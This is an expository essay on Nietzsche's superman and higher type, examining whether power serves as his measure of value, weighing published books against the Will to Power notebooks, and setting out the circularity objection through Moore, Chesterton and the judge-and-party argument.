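# Power as the measure of value in Nietzsche's doctrine of the Superman, and the circularity objection

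## The superman, the higher type and the question of rank

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a German philosopher known mostly for his attack on morality, both Christian and secular. As part of that attack, he claimed that some people rank higher than others, as human beings and not only as poets or generals, and that the morality of modern Europe keeps the higher ones from flourishing. His best-known name for the highest type is the superman (*Übermensch*, also translated "overman"). He often writes as if power determined which types rank above others. Critics reply that this is circular, because the standard used to rank the highest type is itself drawn from that type.

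Nietzsche puts Goethe higher than a contented shopkeeper. Goethe wrote *Faust*, helped to govern a duchy and did research in botany and optics. The shopkeeper sells honest goods, sleeps well, likes his neighbours and wants nothing he hasn't got. Nietzsche drew the contrast with shopkeepers himself. In a note of 1888, which Brian Leiter quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he wrote that the noble person leaves happiness to the great majority, and he counted comfort and "shopkeeperdom" as parts of that happiness.

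Whether Goethe ranks above the shopkeeper depends on the measure. The shopkeeper ranks higher if the measure is contentment, and may well do so if it is harmlessness. Goethe easily ranks higher if the measure is great books, but this still leaves unexplained why books should settle a person's rank as a human being. It also matters who is doing the ranking. According to Leiter, Nietzsche counted himself among his four favourite examples of the higher human being, along with Goethe, Beethoven and Napoleon.

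### The superman and the last man

In Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–5), the hermit Zarathustra comes down from ten years in the mountains and preaches to a market crowd waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them that every creature so far has created something beyond itself, and that human beings should do the same. We shall be to the superman what the ape is to us, "a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment". He says that God is dead and that people who look for meaning in another world slander this one. He therefore asks his hearers to will that the superman shall be the meaning of the earth, but doesn't claim that this is already so. He describes mankind as a rope over an abyss between animal and superman, and says that what is great in human beings is that they are a bridge and not a purpose.

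Zarathustra says very little about what a superman would do. He says more about the people he loves, who prepare the way for the superman and perish in doing so.

The crowd laughs, and Zarathustra tries to shame them by describing the superman's opposite, the last man, who has given up longing. He keeps warm, makes up his quarrels quickly because they are bad for the stomach, works for entertainment and takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. He finds both ruling and obeying too much trouble. He believes he has invented happiness, and his kind lives longest. The delighted crowd shouts for Zarathustra to turn them into last men and tells him he can keep his superman.

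The crowd in the market place prefers the last man to the superman. Zarathustra concludes that his hearers have not understood him, which may be true, but he gives them no reason that a last man would have to accept. His comparison with the ape doesn't help, because it assumes the human point of view, from which the ape is ridiculous. The last men have their own point of view. Among them, anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse of his own accord, and that is presumably where they would expect to find a superman. Each type ranks itself highest. Zarathustra clearly does not rank by survival, since he grants the last man the longest life, and he does not rank by happiness either. In the Prologue, he expresses his own standard only through images of longing, chaos and a dancing star.

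### The higher type

Leiter thinks an account of Nietzsche should give the superman very little weight. He writes that the concept "simply drops out" of the mature work, apart from a brief mention in the autobiography *Ecce Homo*, and he calls it a rhetorical trope in a book that parodies the New Testament. For Leiter, the concept that matters is the "higher man" or higher type, Nietzsche's wider term for the people he ranks above the rest.

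This is wrong as a statement about the word "superman". In section 4 of *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, his last productive year, Nietzsche says that a higher type has appeared in isolated cases in many cultures, and that compared with mankind in the mass it is "a sort of superman". That same year he complained that critics would not accept the Renaissance warlord Cesare Borgia as a higher man and a sort of superman.

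Leiter's claim holds up better as a statement about the idea. In section 3 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche asks which type of human being people should breed and will as the most valuable, not what should replace mankind in the order of living creatures. He adds that this type has often existed already, but always by lucky accident. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the superman lies in the future, and existing humans are a bridge to him. In the 1888 writings, the supermen are mostly historical figures. Nietzsche still wants people to produce the type on purpose, as he did in the earlier book, but he no longer has in mind a being beyond humanity. By then "superman" is a strong word for the higher type, so the same measure has to rank both.

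Leiter gathers five marks of the higher type from Nietzsche's scattered descriptions:

- He is solitary, and he deals with other people as means, or as obstacles, or as places to rest.
- He seeks burdens and responsibilities, in the service of one project that organises his life.
- He is healthy, in the sense of resilient. Nietzsche was ill for most of his adult life and still called himself "healthy at bottom", because he thought he had turned his illness to use.
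- He affirms life, to the point that he would gladly will its eternal return: the same life, with every pain in it, over and over for ever.
- He reveres himself. He has a basic certainty about his own worth that he did not acquire by looking for it.

All five together are enough to make someone a higher type, Leiter thinks, though it isn't obvious that any single one is necessary.

The shopkeeper may have some of the marks on this list. He lacks solitude and probably a great project, but he may be resilient (perhaps he has survived a bankruptcy), and he may affirm his life more readily than Goethe did. Leiter himself points out that anyone superficial and complacent enough might will the eternal return. A unified project does not single out the right people either, since Kant, whom Nietzsche despised, worked with great coherence for decades. The larger difficulty is that a list of marks describes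 a type without explaining why that type is higher rather than merely different.

Some scholars propose power, the obvious candidate, as what the five marks have in common. Leiter objects that this stretches the word a long way, because solitude and self-reverence are not power in any ordinary sense. He can point to another note of 1888, in which Nietzsche places the great man's higher nature in his difference and distance from others, not in any effect he has, "even if he made the whole globe tremble". On that view, Napoleon's rank could not rest on his conquests. Those who favour power can answer with *Beyond Good and Evil*, a book Nietzsche published himself, where the noble human being honours himself as powerful and as having power over himself.

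The remarks about shopkeepers (WP 944) and the globe (WP 876) come from Nietzsche's notebooks. After his mental collapse in 1889, his sister Elisabeth took control of his papers and published a selection from the notebooks as *The Will to Power*, which scholars cite as WP with a section number. His surviving plans give her arrangement little support, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* warns that it leaves a somewhat misleading impression of what the notebooks contain. Nietzsche wrote the notes but did not choose to publish them, so a reading that depends on them alone is weaker.

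### The revaluation and its need for a measure

Revaluation is Nietzsche's project of assessing accepted moral values. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he traces it back to when he was thirteen and asked where evil comes from, which he then answered with God. He later turned this into two questions, asking under what conditions people invented the judgements "good" and "evil", and what those judgements are worth. He says he cared about the origin of morality only as a means of finding out its value.

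In section 6 of the preface, Nietzsche demands that "the value of these values should itself, for once, be examined". Everyone had assumed that the good man is worth more than the evil man, in the sense that he does more for the prosperity of mankind. Nietzsche asks what would follow if the reverse were true, and the good man worked like a narcotic that let people live comfortably now at the expense of the future. Morality would then be to blame if mankind never reached its "highest potential power and splendour".

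Testing a value requires a different value to judge it by. Someone who tests compassion by asking how compassionate it is will find that it passes. So the revaluation needs at least one value that is not under test at that moment. Leiter accordingly separates the "revalued values", such as pity and equality, from the "assessing values" that Nietzsche uses to judge them. But a reader who accepts the preface will also ask what the assessing values are worth. Nietzsche could test them against a further value, and then test that one against another. He could stop and admit that he has no further justification to offer. Or he could claim that his assessing value has a standing that pity and equality lack. Readers who think he did claim this usually name power as that value.

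The preface contains two measures, the prosperity of man in general and the highest power and splendour that the species could reach, and they can give different results. A country of contented shopkeepers with no Goethe might do very well by the first and badly by the second. The second measure also combines two separate qualities, since Goethe's splendour is easy to see but his power has to be argued for.

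The *Genealogy* then gives a history of two moralities. Master morality contrasts good with bad. The nobles, feeling their distance from everyone below them, called themselves and their own conduct good, and "bad" meant little more than common. Slave morality contrasts good with evil. People who were oppressed by the nobles and could not hit back developed a lasting resentment (Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment*), condemned their masters as evil, and then called good whatever was unlike them: mildness, selflessness, concern for others. Nietzsche calls this the slave revolt in morality, and he thinks it succeeded so completely that modern Europeans take its values for morality as such. This history concerns who first used the word "good" and of whom, and no fact about the word's origin can settle whether the nobles were right to use it of themselves.

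### Three claims about power

Will to power is the striving to grow, to overcome resistance and to master, which Nietzsche ascribes to living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate over which part of this striving is central. Bernard Reginster stresses overcoming resistance, so that someone with a will to power wants the obstacle as well as the victory, as a good chess player wants a strong opponent. Richard Schacht, Nadeem Hussain and John Richardson stress growth, strength and expansion. The two readings lead to different judgements of a conqueror whose neighbours all surrender at once, because he expands a great deal but overcomes very little resistance.

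On either reading, people run together three claims that need separate support.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What it implies for Goethe and the shopkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living things seek power | Descriptive | Both men strive for power, whatever they believe they want |
| Power is good | Evaluative | Goethe's life is better in so far as there is more power in it |
| Power is what goodness is | Metaethical | For Goethe's life to be better just is for it to have more power in it |

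The descriptive claim could be true even if the evaluative claim is false. Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Nietzsche called his great teacher, held that endless striving is what makes life bad. A pessimist like him could agree that we all seek power and see that as another reason to regret existence. The evaluative claim could also be true even if the descriptive one is false. Zarathustra's last men seem to have no interest in power, and he thinks less of them for it.

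The evaluative claim also does not entail the metaethical one. Someone can hold that power and friendship are both good, or even that power is the only good, and still think that calling power good adds something to calling it power. The metaethical claim is much stronger. If it is true, a powerful but low type of human being is impossible, and we can know this without examining any actual powerful people. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche answers the question "What is good?" with whatever increases the feeling of power, which fits either claim.

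### Realism and anti-realism about value

Scholars have found both value realism and anti-realism in Nietzsche. Value realism is the view that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realism is the view that there are no such facts.

Schacht reads Nietzsche as a realist about value. On this reading, life is will to power, so the degree of power is an objective measure of value. Goethe would rank above the shopkeeper even if everyone, Goethe included, believed otherwise.

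The usual evidence for anti-realism is a passage in *The Gay Science* where Nietzsche writes that nature is "always value-less" and that whatever has value now has it because we gave it. Leiter takes this literally and concludes that Nietzsche claimed no special standing for his own ranking. An anti-realist of this kind can accept as ordinary facts that Goethe was more creative and tougher than the shopkeeper, and perhaps more powerful, but he denies that any further fact makes Goethe the higher of the two. On this reading, Nietzsche uses violent rhetoric to influence readers who already share enough of his taste to respond to it.

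Some positions fall in between, such as the view that our attitudes create values which then have some objective standing, or that values are fictions we knowingly keep up because we need them. None of these readings fits every passage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nietzsche's talk of creating values is hard to reconcile with his unqualified insistence that his own judgements are correct and his opponents' false. If Nietzsche is a realist, he owes the shopkeeper a reason to accept the ranking that does not already assume Goethe's superiority. If he is an anti-realist, he never promised a proof, but then the shopkeeper can hear him out and disagree without being mistaken.

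## What Nietzsche's texts say about power as the measure of value

The power criterion is the claim that a type, act or value is better the more power it embodies or produces. Readers who attribute it to Nietzsche draw on his notebooks and on the books he finished for publication. The books are stronger evidence, and their most important passages on this point, both from 1888, are section 2 of *The Antichrist* and section 33 of "Skirmishes in a War with the Age", a chapter of *Twilight of the Idols*. Project Gutenberg has both books in Anthony Ludovici's translation.

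### *The Antichrist*, section 2

Nietzsche defines good as whatever raises "the feeling of power, the Will to Power, and power itself in man", and bad as whatever comes from weakness. He describes happiness as the feeling that one's power is growing and that one has overcome some resistance. He wants war rather than peace at any price, and *virtù*, the Renaissance word for ability, rather than moral virtue. He says that the weak and the "botched" should perish, and that other people should help them do so.

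H. L. Mencken translates Nietzsche's question as "What is evil?", while Ludovici has "What is bad?". Ludovici is right, because the German is *schlecht*, which in the *Genealogy* is the nobles' word, not the slaves' word for evil. A reader of Mencken could easily think that Nietzsche was condemning weakness in the moral terms he had attacked the year before.

This passage supports the power criterion more directly than any other in a book Nietzsche finished. But he states the criterion without arguing for it or claiming that it is objective, and its wording makes it hard to apply.

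Nietzsche knew that the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself can occur separately. A drunk man, for example, may feel powerful while his abilities are impaired. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche describes the essence of ecstasy as a feeling of increased strength and lists narcotics among its causes, and elsewhere he blames alcohol for ruining the German intellect. He also observes that poor people who complain about society get a small, intoxicating sensation of power from it, yet he despises complaining as a product of weakness. Under his definitions, the complaint is both good, because it raises the feeling of power, and bad, because it comes from weakness. He tests goodness by effects and badness by origin, and he gives no rule for cases where the two tests conflict.

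He also writes about increases in power, not amounts. An emperor whose power has not grown for twenty years has none of the happiness that Nietzsche describes, while a clerk who is mastering Greek grammar has some. To rank the two as human beings, a reader needs to know how much power each has, or needs a reason to rank people by how fast their power grows.

Finally, in section 2 Nietzsche ranks the things that act on people, such as beliefs, habits and institutions, rather than the people themselves. Someone could hold that hardship is good because it strengthens us without holding that the stronger of two people is the better one. In section 3 he asks which type of person has the higher value, but he calls that type the worthiest of life and the surest guarantee of the future, not the most powerful. Because the sections follow each other closely, it is natural to infer that the higher type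 is the more powerful one, and he probably expected his readers to do so.

### *Twilight of the Idols* on egoism

In section 33 of the "Skirmishes", Nietzsche argues, without using the word "power", that selfishness is worth as much as the person who practises it. He holds that every individual represents either the ascending or the descending line of life. Someone on the ascending line has extraordinary value, because life as a whole takes a step forward in him, and he may take extreme care to get the best conditions for himself. Someone on the descending line has little value, and fairness requires him to take as little as possible from those who have turned out well.

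For Nietzsche, the same behaviour can be admirable in one man and contemptible in another. If Goethe turned visitors away to protect his working mornings, and a man in decline did the same, Nietzsche would approve of Goethe and call the other man a parasite. He also judges pity by who feels it. He attacks pity nearly everywhere, but in section 293 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he allows that it has value when the man who feels it is by nature a master.

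It is hard to tell who is ascending. Nietzsche lists sickness among the signs of decline, and he could exempt his own sickness only by defining health as resilience. Great men are even harder to place. In section 33, the ascending individual is valuable because he carries the collective life forward. But in section 44, Nietzsche writes that a great man is an end and that exhaustion and sterility follow him, and he gives Napoleon as an example. If Napoleon left exhaustion behind, it isn't clear that he carried life forward, and Nietzsche doesn't say how the two sections fit together.

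He comes closer to naming a measure in section 37, where he defends his praise of Cesare Borgia. "Ages should be measured according to their positive forces," he writes. By that measure, he judges the Renaissance the last great age and his own considerate, hard-working century a weak one. Here he proposes force as a measure in a book he prepared for publication, but he applies it to whole ages and gives no unit.

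### The notebooks

Nietzsche is blunter in the notebooks. In WP 674, he asks what the objective measure of value is and answers, "Solely the quantum of enhanced and organized power." In WP 710, he considers basing a scientific order of values on a numerical scale of force and dismisses all other values as prejudices. In WP 858, he writes that the amount of power a person is determines that person's rank, and that the rest is cowardice.

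The notes in *The Will to Power* (WP) contain parts of a power criterion that Nietzsche's finished books lack. WP 674 includes the word "objective", WP 710 introduces the idea of a scale, and WP 858 applies the measure directly to the rank of persons. If all three notes could be relied on, they would together provide a complete criterion.

The claim about value in WP 55 is conditional, though people often present it as more definite. Nietzsche writes that there is "nothing to life that has value, except the degree of power", but only "assuming that life itself is the will to power". A reader who rejects that assumption can accept the whole sentence without concluding that power is the measure of value. Nietzsche sometimes accepted the assumption, since he says in *Beyond Good and Evil* that life is will to power. Even so, in WP 55 he only asserts that the conclusion about value would follow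 from it, and whether value can follow from what living things seek is a separate problem.

The status of these notes is a problem because Nietzsche planned a book called *The Will to Power* but never completed it. Nietzsche's sister put the published volume together with help from his friend and copyist Heinrich Köselitz. According to the preface to the English edition at Project Gutenberg, they had "very little more than a vast collection of notes and rough drafts". The volume's arrangement affects how people read the notes. In the English edition of *The Will to Power* (1913), WP 674 is in a part titled "The Principles of a New Valuation", so readers encounter it as a principle, although in the notebook it was one entry among many, some of which Nietzsche used and some of which he dropped.

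The compilers also decided which notes would appear side by side. In WP 675, which they placed directly after the note on the objective measure (WP 674), Nietzsche writes that all valuations are only narrow perspectives in the service of the will to power. If that is true of all valuations, it is true of the one in WP 674, and it is hard to see how a narrow perspective could also be an objective measure. Perhaps he had an answer, or perhaps he was trying out two incompatible thoughts in his notebooks. He never had to resolve the conflict, because he never presented the two notes to readers as parts of one doctrine.

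The best-known discarded note is WP 1067, which closes the volume with the line "This world is the will to power—and nothing besides!" Mazzino Montinari, who edited the standard critical edition of Nietzsche's works, showed that Nietzsche had rejected the passage by the spring of 1887. Leiter reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the compilers printed it against Nietzsche's intentions. Commentators had treated it for decades as the high point of his philosophy.

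According to Montinari, the only trace of WP 1067 in the published works is section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, and there too Nietzsche says the world is will to power only if we accept certain assumptions. The philosopher Maudemarie Clark points out that one of these assumptions is that the will causes things to happen, which Nietzsche denies in other books. She thinks he is being ironic and showing how a philosopher reads his own values into nature. A few pages earlier, he accuses the Stoics of doing this.

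Montinari's discovery doesn't refute WP 55 or WP 674. Nietzsche discarded a claim about what the world consists of, and the passage that made that claim famous doesn't mention the measure of value. The condition in WP 55 concerns only life, and Nietzsche published that narrower claim more than once. But the discovery does show that *The Will to Power* can include, even in its most prominent place, a passage that Nietzsche did not believe when he stopped writing. Anyone who relies on one of the other notes therefore needs further reason to think he stood by it, and the obvious place to look is in the books he finished.

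### Leiter and Hussain on the published books

Leiter argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nietzsche presents power as an objective criterion of value only in the notebooks. In the published works, Nietzsche often says that life is will to power, but he doesn't use this to argue that power is what has value. Leiter also argues that if will to power were Nietzsche's fundamental principle, we would expect him to discuss it when he looked back over his own work. He did this in the new prefaces he wrote for his earlier books in 1886 and in *Ecce Homo* in 1888, where he goes through his writings one by one, but he says almost nothing about will to power in either place.

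Hussain, in *Nietzsche's Metaethical Stance*, replies that Leiter should look for "life" rather than "power". In the prefaces and in *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche judges philosophies, religions and works of art by whether they express rising or declining life, which is the role a fundamental standard should have. Nietzsche also connects life with power in his published books. In section 6 of *The Antichrist*, he defines life as an instinct for growth, for lasting, for gathering forces, for power. In the epilogue to *The Case of Wagner*, also from 1888, he calls master morality the language of "ascending life, of the will to power as the principle of life". Given these definitions, the section on egoism is about power even though it doesn't use the word. Hussain also observes that Nietzsche wrote *The Antichrist*, which has the plainest statement of all, after the prefaces, so the absence of power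 from the prefaces is weaker evidence for Leiter's reading.

Leiter concludes that when Nietzsche calls something valuable for life, he means the lives of higher men. Nietzsche can't mean every life, because he despised most of the lives around him. On this reading, to say that a morality harms life is just to say that it harms the higher type, so we can't use "life" to decide who belongs to that type.

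Hussain is more convincing than Leiter on whether the standard appears in Nietzsche's published works. His reading explains why Nietzsche defines life in terms of power, and it doesn't rely on the notebooks. Leiter's reading fits the preface to the *Genealogy* well, but it fits section 33 of the "Skirmishes" poorly. Nietzsche says there that we find out what an individual is worth by seeing whether he represents the ascending or the descending line of life, which would be pointless if we had to know his worth first.

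Leiter's point about the word "objective" is better supported. Elsewhere in *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche says that no living person can judge the value of life, because to do so he would have to stand outside it. Someone who condemns life only reveals what kind of life his own is. The same should hold for someone who praises life, as Nietzsche constantly does. He uses life as his standard in these books while denying that anyone can certify it. Hussain does not really dispute this. He grants that power could be Nietzsche's fundamental value without implying any particular theory about the status of values, and he looks for signs of such a theory first in WP 55. His survey ends by considering whether Nietzsche had any settled view on the matter.

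Leiter's caution about the notebooks also applies to his own account. Several sayings he uses to describe the higher type come from them, including WP 876, on the great man whose rank does not depend on making the globe tremble. He can fairly reply that he usually has a published passage to the same effect, and that he objects to doctrines that rest on the notes alone. That rule is sensible, and it should apply equally to every interpreter's quotations.

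### Rank without effects

In section 287 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that faith, not works, decides a person's rank. By faith he means the certainty that a noble soul has about itself. In section 50 of the "Skirmishes" in *Twilight of the Idols*, he wonders whether Goethe was a beautiful episode that achieved nothing for Germany or Europe, then suggests that being of no use to anybody may be part of greatness. Both passages conflict with a crude power criterion, which ranks people by how much they make happen.

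Nietzsche's treatment of the German Empire is even harder to reconcile with a crude reading. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, had united the German states under Prussia by 1871, after three victorious wars, and the new empire was by ordinary measures the strongest power on the Continent. Yet Nietzsche writes in *Twilight of the Idols* that "Power *stultifies*," and reports that when foreigners ask him whether Germany still has any philosophers or poets, he blushes and says, "Yes, Bismarck!" He explains the decline by arguing that a nation has only so much seriousness and will, and what it uses for armies, trade and high politics it no longer has for thought. Culture and the state are antagonists, he says, and the great periods of culture have been periods of political decline.

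A defender of the power criterion has two replies. One is that the Empire was weaker than it looked. Nietzsche says something like this in section 39 of the "Skirmishes", where he counts the Empire among the half-measures of modern democracy and calls it a decaying form of the state. The other is that culture is also a kind of power. Nietzsche remarks that France became newly important as a cultural force just as Germany became a great political power. Both replies may be right, but each depends on what "power" means.

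### Five meanings of "power"

The plainest meaning of "power" is domination of other people. Nietzsche uses the word in this sense in section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he describes life as essentially the overpowering of whatever is foreign and weaker.

Bernard Reginster takes power to mean the overcoming of resistance, and his best evidence may be section 38 of the "Skirmishes". Nietzsche says there that we should measure freedom, in individuals and in nations, by the resistance they have to overcome and the effort it takes them to stay on top. The freest man lives "five paces away from tyranny". The tyrants may be a man's own instincts, and Nietzsche's finest example of someone who kept such instincts in order is Julius Caesar. He also says that liberal institutions promote freedom while people are still fighting for them, but stop doing so once the institutions are secure.

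John Richardson argues that each of a person's drives tends to turn the others to its own ends, and that a drive has power in so far as it succeeds. A scholar is powerful in this sense if his curiosity turns his vanity and rivalry to the service of his research. Leiter thinks this explains behaviour somewhat better than Reginster's account does, but that it fits badly with a passage in the *Genealogy* where Nietzsche says that every animal strives for the greatest feeling of power.

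That feeling is a separate meaning of "power", and it comes first in the list in *The Antichrist*. The remaining meaning is organised capacity, the range of things a person or group can do with forces that work together. This is the natural sense of "organized power" in WP 674, and *virtù* is close to it.

The five often go together, which is why Nietzsche can move from one to another without seeming to change the subject. But they give different results when used to compare Napoleon, Goethe and Bismarck's state. Nietzsche himself counts both men as members of the higher type and the state as a symptom of decline.

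| Meaning of "power" | Likely order |
| --- | --- |
| Domination of others | Napoleon, Bismarck's state, Goethe |
| Overcoming resistance | Napoleon and Goethe in no clear order, then the established state |
| One drive directing the others | Goethe, Napoleon; the state's place is disputable |
| Organised capacity | Bismarck's state, Napoleon, Goethe |
| Feeling of power | No stable order |

Domination cannot be Nietzsche's measure of value. Ranking by domination would place Napoleon first, since he controlled most of the Continent at his height, and would also place Bismarck's state far above Goethe, who had authority over only some of the affairs of a small duchy.

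Measuring power by the resistance overcome gives a result Nietzsche could accept. Napoleon rose from Corsica to master a revolution that, Nietzsche says, had been producing the opposite type of man. Goethe had to discipline the sentimentality and unreality of the eighteenth century, which he carried in himself. The state overcame a good deal of resistance in its wars but much less once it was secure, so it ranks lower by the test in section 38. The measure cannot rank Napoleon against Goethe, however, because there is no common unit for comparing the resistance of the Austrian army with that of one's own sentimentality.

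By Richardson's definition of power, Goethe probably ranks first. In section 49, Nietzsche praises him for opposing the separation of reason, feeling and will, for making history and natural science serve him, and for disciplining himself into a whole. Napoleon also had a commanding drive, but it may have crowded out his other drives rather than employed them. The German Empire is harder to rank, because Nietzsche complains that politics has "swallowed up" all seriousness about intellectual things in Germany, which sounds rather like one drive bending all the others to its purpose. If swallowing counts as directing, the Empire is an excellent case of power in this sense. To rank it below Goethe, Nietzsche would have to say that a drive shows more power when the others stay active and useful under it. That claim is attractive, but it goes beyond Richardson's definition.

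Measuring power as organised capacity completely reverses Nietzsche's ranking. Bismarck's state had railways, universities, heavy industry and a conscript army. Napoleon had some of these on a smaller scale, and he left a legal system that outlived his empire. Goethe had none of them. Nietzsche would object that the German Empire's organisation was already decaying, and in section 39 he names Russia as the only great nation with lasting power. But the Russian Empire collapsed in 1917, a year before the German one, so his judgement about which states were strong was evidently not a measurement. It is also awkward for the objective reading that organised capacity, the meaning closest to the wording of WP 674, ranks Goethe last.

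If the feeling of power is the measure of value, it can apply to a state's citizens but not to the state itself, which has no feelings. A patriot who had been drinking on the day of a victory may well have felt more powerful than Goethe did on most days of his life. Napoleon must have felt more powerful at Austerlitz than on the retreat from Moscow, so his rank would change from year to year.

### What the texts settle

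Nietzsche's finished books show, even without the notebooks, that he used power as a standard of value. He says so in section 2 of *The Antichrist*, and the passages on rising and declining life support it. The books also show that by power he did not mean domination or the size of a person's effects on the world.

These passages don't show that Nietzsche thought the standard was objective. The evidence for that is WP 674 and a few similar notes. The passages also don't show that power was his only standard. In the *Genealogy* he speaks of the highest power and splendour, and in the preface to *The Antichrist* he asks his readers to be superior to mankind in power, in loftiness of soul and in contempt. Listing loftiness of soul separately suggests that he didn't see it as simply a form of power, but this is weak evidence because he liked to pile up near-synonyms.

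The meaning of "power" is also open, and the choice of meaning affects who ranks highest. Hussain describes a traditional solution, which treats power as a general heading covering health, creativity, intelligence and a strong will, because each helps give a person power over himself and his surroundings. This would explain why Nietzsche habitually praises them together. But the reader must still decide how much each one counts. A reader who gives great weight to Goethe's self-command and very little to Bismarck's army will get Nietzsche's ranking, but he will need a reason for those weights other than that they put Goethe above Bismarck.

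## The circularity objection and its four forms

A reader who settles on a meaning of "power" because it puts Goethe above Bismarck's empire has already ranked them, so measuring their power afterwards tells him nothing new. Critics of Nietzsche make the same complaint about the power criterion as a whole. In steps, their objection is this:

1. One person ranks above another only by some standard.
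2. Nietzsche's standard is power.
3. A standard can show that powerful people rank above others only if we have a reason to accept it that doesn't already assume that they do.
4. Every reason Nietzsche gives for accepting the standard of power does assume this.
5. So the standard of power does not show that powerful people rank above others.

The objection challenges only Nietzsche's argument for his ranking. Goethe may well rank above the shopkeeper even if that argument is circular, just as a man who vouches for his own honesty may well be honest.

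Nietzsche sometimes seems to reject step 3. In the chapter of *Twilight of the Idols* on Socrates, he writes that whatever needs proof can't be worth much, and that where good custom still has authority, people command and don't argue. But if he rejects the need for proof, he accepts the conclusion, because he no longer claims to have shown anything. He also makes these remarks as part of a long argument against Socrates.

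Most of the dispute is about step 4. Critics give four arguments for it, often without distinguishing them. They argue that the criterion is a disguised definition, that the powerful are judging their own case, that the measure needs a further measure, and that believers in power offer their own high scores as evidence for the measure.

### A definition in disguise

If "higher" means "more powerful", then "the more powerful type is the higher type" means only that the more powerful type is more powerful, and the shopkeeper can agree without conceding anything. If "higher" means something else, such as "more worth producing", the claim could be false, and Nietzsche needs an argument for it.

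The philosopher G. E. Moore made a general argument of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "powerful", for example, then anyone who knew that a man was powerful and still asked whether this was good would be confused, like someone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question makes sense, and a pessimist like Schopenhauer could answer no. Moore called such questions open, and concluded that "good" does not mean "powerful", "pleasant", or anything else philosophers had proposed.

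Moore's argument concerns only the meanings of words. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Someone might likewise hold that goodness is power, as a discovery about goodness and not a definition of the word. But chemists could split water into two gases and measure them, which gave them evidence that didn't assume the answer. It is hard to think of a comparable experiment on goodness.

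Nietzsche probably never meant to define "good" as power. In *The Antichrist* he does ask "What is good?" and answer in terms of power, which looks like a definition. But a year earlier, in the *Genealogy*, he had argued at length that the nobles and the people they oppressed meant different things by "good". Someone who believes that can't also believe that the word just means "powerful". So his claim that power is good isn't a tautology, but he still needs an argument for it.

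The English journalist and Christian apologist G. K. Chesterton asked for that argument early on, in *Heretics* (1905). He starts from Zarathustra's saying that man is something to be surpassed. To surpass someone is to do better by a standard that applies to both. A hare can be faster than a tortoise because both of them move, but it can't be faster than a triangle. A superman who beats us only at being a superman has therefore not surpassed us. Chesterton adds that if the superman is better than we are, we may as well call him a saint, but if he is merely stronger, we have no reason to kneel to him, and he will have to reckon with whatever strength we have.

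Chesterton admits that force is a standard, though he denies that force alone will ever make people think a man their superior. This concedes more than it seems to, because Goethe and the shopkeeper both have some power, so power meets his demand for a standard that applies to both. He objects that the step from "stronger" to "better" is missing. He is right that Nietzsche needs to justify this step, but he hasn't shown that it can't be justified. He also assumes that a better man would be a saintly one, which Nietzsche argues against in several books.

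Chesterton next attacks the vocabulary. In *Orthodoxy*, Chesterton (1909) complains that people who don't dare to say what they think is good talk about what is "high" instead. He calls "upper man" or "over man" "a physical metaphor from acrobats or alpine climbers". If Nietzsche had written "the purer man" or "the sadder man", a reader could have argued with him. "Higher type" sounds like both a measurement and a compliment, although being higher doesn't make a steeple better than a cottage.

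This criticism is fair to the Prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where Nietzsche gives his standard only in images, but less fair to the later books. Chesterton says that Nietzsche had no idea what sort of man he wanted evolution to produce, but Nietzsche names power as his standard in *The Antichrist* and describes Goethe in some detail in *Twilight of the Idols*. In *Orthodoxy*, Chesterton attributes the circular argument to other people, who call evolution good because it produces good things, and call things good because they help evolution. He compares this to an elephant standing on a tortoise while the tortoise stands on the elephant. Nietzsche doesn't argue like this in *The Antichrist*, where he says he is not asking what should come after mankind.

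### The powerful as judges in their own case

The judge-and-party objection is that the superior type is also the judge of who is superior. Critics can take this objection almost word for word from Nietzsche's account of how the nobles arrived at their values.

In the First Essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals*, Nietzsche attacks a theory that he ascribes to certain English psychologists. According to the theory, people first called unselfish acts good because they benefited from those acts, and later forgot the reason. Nietzsche replies that the word came instead from the nobles, who applied it to themselves. In one English translation, the nobles "arrogated to themselves the right to create values" out of their feeling of distance from everyone below them.

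The older translation by Horace Samuel adds that the nobles did this "for their own profit". Critics shouldn't rely on the phrase, because nothing in the German corresponds to it. It also fits badly with Nietzsche's next remark, that usefulness had nothing to do with the matter. His nobles are sincere, and so pleased with themselves that it doesn't occur to them to look for the good anywhere else.

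A few pages later Nietzsche adds evidence from language. He claims that ruling classes have most often named themselves after their superior power, as "the lords" or "the commanders", or after its most visible sign, as "the rich". The Greek nobility also called themselves "the truthful", and by implication called the common man a liar. Nietzsche's etymologies are often doubtful (he derives the Latin *bonus*, "good", from a word for a warrior), but it is clear enough from the pattern he describes that the people who hold the title also choose it.

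Oscar Levy, who edited the English edition of *The Genealogy of Morals* in 1913, noted that Nietzsche wrote the book to complete doctrines he had only sketched in *Beyond Good and Evil*, especially in section 260. In that section, the person judging value even more obviously has a stake in the judgment. The noble man feels that he determines values and needs nobody's approval. He judges that what harms him is harmful in itself, and he honours whatever he finds in himself. Nietzsche calls such a morality self-glorification, and he means the term as a description and mostly as praise.

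Hussain's comparison with cricket helps show what such a judgement is worth. A batsman who hits the ball over the boundary really has scored six runs, although the rule exists only because members of a private club in London voted for it. Now suppose that a club of big hitters votes to count only sixes. Its members will top the table, and the table will be accurate, but a spectator will learn very little from it about whether they are the best cricketers. In the same way, the nobles may truly be good by the rules they made, and the shopkeeper can admit this and live as before.

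The judge-and-party objection discredits the nobles' testimony about themselves, but it doesn't weaken any other evidence for the power criterion. Courts likewise remove a judge who has a stake in the case because his verdict would be weak evidence of who is right, even if it happened to be correct.

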